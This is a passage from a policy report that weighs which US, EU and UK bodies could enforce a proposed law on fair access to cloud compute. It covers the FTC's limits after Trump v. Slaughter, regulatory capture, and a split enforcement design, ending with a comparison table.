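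Section 301(a)(7) of Ramzanali's model bill requires the FTC to enforce the new law against carriers regulated under the Communications Act, despite any limit on its jurisdiction. Ramzanali added the clause to cover telephone companies that start selling cloud services. It would also let the FTC keep enforcing the law if the FCC classified cloud computing as a carrier service. The override applies only to the new law, however, so the FTC could still lose its ordinary consumer-protection powers over the same business.

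### How the model bill divides enforcement

Section 301(a) gives the job to the FTC, the Justice Department and every state attorney general. Each would use powers it already has under antitrust or consumer law.

A breach would count as an unfair method of competition, so the FTC could hold its own proceeding and order the provider to stop. It could also go straight to federal court in its own name and ask for a civil penalty. The Justice Department could demand documents and sue as it does in antitrust cases.

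A state could ask a court to order a provider to stop favouring its affiliate. But the bill lets a state sue on behalf of its residents only when they are "natural persons" (human beings), so a startup that lost its cluster would have to sue for its own damages.

Having several enforcers makes it harder for one office to suppress a case. State officials do act on their own. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging violations of consumer-protection law, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. But the bill names no lead enforcer among the two federal agencies, the 50 states and the territories, so a provider could face several investigations of one refusal, or none if each office assumed another had taken the case. Courts might also disagree about what "similarly situated" means. Every office that obtained the request log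 would also hold another copy of developers' plans.

The bill's larger gap is that it divides up enforcement but assigns monitoring to no one. No agency would receive logs, check posted capacity or carry out audits. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would publish lists of cloud products, but only to define categories and decide which services must work together.

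The bill also does not expressly let the FTC write rules. It refers to "regulations promulgated under this Act" but does not require the FTC to issue any. This could matter a lot because in 2024 a federal judge in Texas ruled that the FTC Act does not let the agency write substantive rules about unfair methods of competition, and the FTC later dropped its appeal. If Congress wants the FTC to define a complete request or set the format of the log, it should explicitly give the agency that power in the law.

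### The FCC, FERC and the Commerce Department

The **FCC** has the most relevant experience of any US agency, but it lacks authority over compute access. It worked with New York's regulators to measure whether Bell Atlantic gave its rivals equal service, and it still hears complaints against carriers.

The Communications Act imposes heavy duties on telecommunications services and few on information services. On 2 January 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled that broadband providers offer only an information service and struck down the FCC's net neutrality rules. Inside Global Tech's *Sixth Circuit Strikes Down FCC Net Neutrality Rules* (2025) concludes that the FCC will generally have no direct role in regulating broadband unless Congress acts.

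The definition the court used is an even bigger obstacle to FCC regulation of compute. Under that definition, as quoted in UTC's *Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals Overturns FCC Net Neutrality Order* (2025), an information service offers the capability for storing, transforming, processing or retrieving information, among other things, by way of telecommunications. That describes a rented server better than it describes a broadband line. The judges also interpreted the statute for themselves, because the Supreme Court had told courts in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings. The FCC therefore has little chance of regulating compute by reinterpreting its existing law.

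Congress could give the agency the authority directly. But if Congress did so by classifying cloud computing as a carrier service, the exemption that excludes the FTC would apply, and the law would need a clause like section 301(a)(7) to let both agencies act.

**FERC** already has nearly every tool that a compute overseer would need, including the OASIS rules, audits, a hotline and a complaint procedure. But its statutes cover electricity, gas, oil pipelines and hydropower. A data centre's demand for electricity doesn't bring the accelerators inside it under FERC, and interpreting an energy law that broadly would risk the same defeat the FCC suffered. FERC is more useful as a source of recruits. An auditor who has checked whether a utility exaggerated its safety margin would need some months to learn about clusters, but would already know how to recognise a doubtful claim about reserves.

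The **Commerce Department** knows more about chips than the other agencies because it controls their export. In 2024 it proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of every foreign customer. Section 203 of the model bill would give it 90 days to finish that rule, leaving out the proposed reports on training large AI models. The department would then know which foreigners rent compute, but not which American startups a provider had turned away.

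Commerce's aims are a bigger problem than its data. If a provider refused a Canadian lab and gave the accelerators to its own American affiliate, an overseer of access should ask whether the provider treated the two alike, but an agency responsible for national security and trade might welcome the result. Under the Defense Production Act, Commerce also runs the system that puts defence orders ahead of others at American factories. Ramzanali notes that the government could use the same Act to allocate cloud capacity for defence if it designated cloud computing as critical infrastructure. An agency that sometimes directs compute to the government's own projects is badly placed to judge whether a provider allocated it neutrally.

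NIST, the part of Commerce that writes technical standards and does not police companies, would fit well. It could define "linked block", "operating reserve" and "out-of-service accelerator" so that all providers calculate free capacity the same way.

### A new digital regulator

Congress could instead create an agency for the purpose. The best-known proposal is the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, which Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced in July 2023. The bill, which did not become law, would have set up a five-member commission to police competition and privacy on large online platforms and to license the biggest of them.

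A new agency could hire engineers from the start, and its statute could give it live access to providers' systems. The statute would also avoid arguments about whether a law from 1914 or 1934 covers accelerators.

Creating a new agency would also take time. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and it opened that quickly because it took over staff and duties from existing regulators. A compute regulator would have few staff or duties to take over. In the meantime, providers could commit several years of new capacity by contract.

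It is hard to decide how broad the agency's job should be. A commission that also handled children's privacy and social media might never get round to operating reserves, while one that handled only compute would deal with the same three companies every week and depend on their engineers for advice. Giving the agency the power to license is also risky, because a regulator that can close a provider's business could use that threat to influence it in matters unrelated to fair access.

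### Where the European cloud cases stand

The European Commission is much closer than any US agency to regulating the largest clouds. In June 2026 it took the provisional view that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither meets the law's usual size thresholds. Its reasons, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, are that the two are the EU's largest clouds, that customers find it hard to leave them, and that their AI tools and partnerships have become a "decisive factor" in choosing a provider. Pala (2026), in *EU moves to bring Amazon, Microsoft cloud services under tougher competition rules*, reports that the Commission also found that both companies seem to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems.

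Amazon disputes this. In ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*, a company spokesperson argues that AWS faces healthy competition and that the EU's Data Act already regulates clouds comprehensively. The Data Act does already cover switching between providers, but it does not help a customer who cannot get accelerators.

The latest report, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* of 30 November, cited two unnamed people who expected the Commission to designate both services, with a decision due within weeks. If it comes in late December, the companies will have until about late June 2027 to comply, 19 months after the Commission opened its investigations on 18 November 2025.

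Designation would not create a compute-access obligation. The existing duties deal with other things:

- The ban on self-preferencing, the rule that Google broke, may not extend beyond rankings.
- The rules on portability and interoperability help customers who want to leave a provider or use two at once. A developer that nobody will supply gains little from them.
- The duty to offer fair and non-discriminatory access applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, and leaves out clouds.
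- A gatekeeper may not use its business customers' private data to compete with them. This one is directly useful, because it could stop a provider's AI lab from studying how rival customers use their clusters.

CNA's sources also mentioned new conditions for the two clouds but gave no details. The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission extend a duty from one type of service to another without a new law, so the Commission could apply the fair-access rule for app stores to clouds. That would be the closest any major economy has come to a compute-access obligation. But the rule covers general conditions of access, and providers would argue that it doesn't cover priority during a shortage.

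The case leaves out Google Cloud, the third-largest provider. CNA gives it 14% of the world market, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure, and Microsoft has complained that regulators are ignoring Google's growth. The omission may be tolerable in a case about switching, but it would be serious in one about accelerators, because Google has its own AI business to favour.

### Where Britain stands

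In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a long investigation of the cloud market, which focused mainly on fees for moving data out, technical barriers to switching, and Microsoft's software licences. It accepted voluntary commitments from providers in March 2026. The CMA was trying to make it easier to leave a provider, which has little to do with getting accelerators from one.

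By June the CMA was investigating whether Microsoft has strategic market status, the British equivalent of gatekeeper status. The investigation covers Microsoft's software, and the CMA has nine months from its start to reach a decision, which should come in early 2027. *The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) describes responses from organisations as small as a parish council.

British law would allow more than this. If the CMA designated a company for its cloud business, it could ban the company from offering discriminatory terms or using its position to favour its own products. These bans could cover a provider that puts its AI lab ahead of rival customers. The CMA would first have to complete a designation for cloud services, then write the specific requirement and consult on it, so a British rule on accelerators is at least a year away and probably more.

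Both authorities can demand internal data, and the CMA has its own unit of data scientists and engineers. Their independence is harder to rate. The European Commission's leaders are politicians nominated by national governments, and the EU is openly trying to build up its own technology companies, so it might be tempted to use an access rule to favour them. In January 2025 British ministers, who wanted the CMA to do more for economic growth, replaced its chair with a former head of Amazon's UK business. This shows that ministers can change a competition authority's leadership when they dislike its direction, though not that the CMA has gone easy on Amazon.

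### Presidential control after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, Congress assumed it could protect US regulators from that kind of intervention. The law creating the FTC let the president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without citing any of these grounds. He wrote that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

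Slaughter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases in-house and sues companies in the name of the United States. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he concluded, the president must be free to fire the people who use it. The Court overruled what was left of the 1935 decision.

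The majority also argued, on practical grounds, that an agency insulated from the president is still political because it tends to answer to Congress instead, and that voters then have trouble knowing whom to blame. This argument has some merit, since an FTC commissioner who ignored favouritism by a big provider would have been hard for voters to hold accountable under the old rule too. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two other justices, objected that the ruling upset practices going back to the first independent commission in 1887 and left it unclear which other officials had lost their protection.

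The ruling almost certainly applies to most of the candidate agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists FERC among dozens of bodies whose similar removal protections now look precarious. The FCC's statute never contained a for-cause removal protection. The Commerce Department and the Justice Department have always answered to the president, and a new digital commission with power to write rules and sue would also have to answer to the president.

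The Federal Reserve is the exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld protections for the Fed's governors because of the central bank's distinct history, which a compute regulator does not share.

This matters more for compute than for most of the FTC's work. Suppose a provider illegally passes over a lab that has criticised the president. The case could stall without any White House order about accelerators, because commissioners who knew that others had lost their jobs for having the wrong priorities could put it last. Courts seldom help. The Supreme Court repeated in its opinion that the executive decides which violations to pursue and how aggressively, and since 1985 judges have generally refused to review an agency's decision not to act.

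Outsiders may find it very hard to tell political pressure from ordinary enforcement. In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company began pitching its share offering, and Curi suggests that the administration's focus on the company appears to confirm the warning. But the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI, and a spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify. Both companies' models had also been involved in security incidents, so the public facts are consistent with ordinary enforcement too.

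The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as seemingly aimed more at American leadership in the industry than at regulation. Holding both posts is not improper, but if the FTC enforced a compute law, the same person could help discuss national AI priorities and read confidential logs of rival developers' plans. Ordinary secrecy rules stop an agency from disclosing such logs to the public or a competitor. A compute law would also have to stop it from sharing them with the rest of the government without a court order.

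### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service describes several ways to limit presidential control of an agency without restricting the president's power to fire its officials. Congress can set procedures that the agency must follow, require a quorum or a supermajority for it to act, or split its powers among several bodies.

A voting rule that requires support from both parties is easy to get around. If a five-member commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes for any decision, at least one vote must come from the other party. But the president can fire both minority members and leave their seats empty, and Congress has to choose what happens then. If the law requires four votes, the remaining three members can do nothing, and a provider that breaks the rules goes unpunished. If the law requires four-fifths of the members in office, the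 remaining three can act by themselves.

Splitting the powers is more promising. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left room for bodies whose powers are only "of an investigative and informative nature", a phrase it took from a 1976 case. Congress might therefore be able to protect the leaders of an office that collects logs, runs parity tests and publishes the results, as long as it cannot punish anyone.

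Nobody knows whether this would hold up in court. The Court described an agency as using executive power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, and forcing a provider to hand over its records might count as that. The law could reduce the risk by itself requiring every provider to send its log each night, so that the protected office would only receive it. If a provider stopped sending its log, the office would publish that fact, and the FTC, the Justice Department or a state would go to court.

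### Capture by industry and misuse by government

Besides falling under political control, regulators can come to serve the companies they regulate, which economists call capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer who later became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He explained that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that the supervision was almost entirely nominal, and that the commission would lean further towards the railways' view as it got older. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues more generally that a few companies with a great deal at stake will put more effort into influencing a regulator than thousands of customers with a little at stake each.

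A compute overseer would be unusually exposed to conflicts of interest, because very few people have run a cluster of 50,000 accelerators and most of them work for the providers or their affiliates. If the overseer bans recent employees, it will struggle to hire anyone competent, but if it welcomes them, it will employ people who own shares in the providers or hope to return. A reasonable compromise is to hire them, make them sell the shares, keep them off their former employer's cases for two years, and bar them from working for a provider for a similar time after they leave the overseer. The overseer will have to pay higher salaries to make up for these restrictions.

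Capture would probably happen gradually, through decisions that would each look defensible. The overseer might accept a reserve of 8% where the failure records support 5%, or agree that an affiliate's order was too different to compare.

Misuse by government could be more sudden than misuse by a provider, and would be harder to escape. A developer that one provider mistreats can try the other two, although they may be full in a shortage. If a politicised overseer signals that nobody will investigate refusals of that developer, all three providers learn at once that they can safely refuse it. A government could also help a favoured lab by threatening to audit a provider unless it finds room for that lab.

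Even without a compute overseer, the government can put pressure on providers because it buys cloud services, controls chip exports and can put defence orders first. An access law would add little to this pressure if the overseer could only establish whether a refusal was unfair, but a lot if it could decide which developers deserve compute or reserve capacity for groups it chooses. Congress should therefore let the overseer restore a customer to its lost place in the queue, but not rank customers by their value to the country. If the country needs compute for defence, the government should take it openly under the Defense Production Act, and the provider should record that it was taken under that Act.

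### Dividing the work

No single US agency meets all six criteria, so it makes sense to give different parts of the job to different bodies.

An **independent technical operator** would run the capacity website, receive the logs and calculate the parity tests. It could be a non-profit funded by a levy on providers, with no provider or AI developer on its board. It would need direct access to inventory systems. The agency would have to supervise it and make the final decisions, because US courts are wary of private bodies that exercise government power. In a similar arrangement that the Supreme Court upheld in 2025, a private company calculates the charges that fund rural telephone service and the FCC makes the decisions.

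The agency would write the rules, order audits and bring cases. In the United States this should be the FTC, provided Congress expressly gives it power to make rules, creates a permanent compute unit within it and includes the common-carrier override. The FTC is slow and no longer independent of the president, but it has the broadest power to obtain information and would need less new law than the other candidates.

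**Referees** would handle urgent complaints. If the agency's chair chose the referee for each dispute, the chair could pick someone likely to rule the way the chair wanted. Drawing a name at random from a standing panel, after removing anyone with a conflict of interest, prevents that and takes no extra time.

**Courts** would impose the fines and enforce orders to supply. Federal judges serve for life, so neither a president nor a provider can remove them for an unwelcome ruling. Courts can act only when someone brings a case, so state attorneys general and injured customers should be able to sue even when the federal agencies do nothing, as the model bill allows.

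The duty to publish the reasons for rulings should extend to decisions to drop a case. Favouritism is easiest to hide in these decisions, because an agency has to explain a ruling against a company but can often close an investigation without giving reasons. Suppose the FTC drops a lab's complaint because the lab's finances looked weak. If its published decisions show that it pursued a similar complaint from a lab with weaker finances, journalists and members of Congress can ask why.

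Dividing the work adds days each time a case is transferred, may lead the bodies to blame one another for mistakes, and exposes confidential logs to more people. The operator could limit that exposure by holding the only full copy and letting the others read just the entries they need for a particular case. But three or four bodies would be harder to capture or intimidate than one, and they could more easily notice one another's failures.

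The table compares the candidates as they stand in December 2026.

| Candidate | Authority over compute access | Power to get data | Technical staff | Speed | Independence | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | Needs a new law and a carrier override | Very broad | Some, few with cluster experience | Slow | President can fire its leaders | Strong rules, but none built for keeping logs from the White House |
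| Justice Department and states | Needs a new law | Good once a case is open | Few engineers | Slow | Department answers to the president, states do not | Many offices, so many copies |
| FCC | None, and courts unlikely to stretch the old law | Good for carriers | Network engineers | Months for some complaints | President can fire its leaders | Used to confidential filings |
| FERC | None | Very good within energy | Auditors and grid engineers | From weeks to years | Protection now doubtful | Used to confidential filings |
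| Commerce Department | None | Chip exports, perhaps foreign cloud customers | NIST is strong | Could be quick | Weak, with security and trade aims | Used to sensitive data, but shares the government's aims |
| New digital regulator | Whatever Congress writes | Could include live access | Could hire for the job | A year or more to open | President could fire its leaders | Depends on the law |
| European Commission | Close for switching, not yet for allocation | Broad | Some | About 19 months to first duties | Political leadership, wants European champions | Established rules |
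| UK CMA | Possible after designation | Broad | Data and engineering unit | At least a year | Ministers can replace the chair | Established rules |
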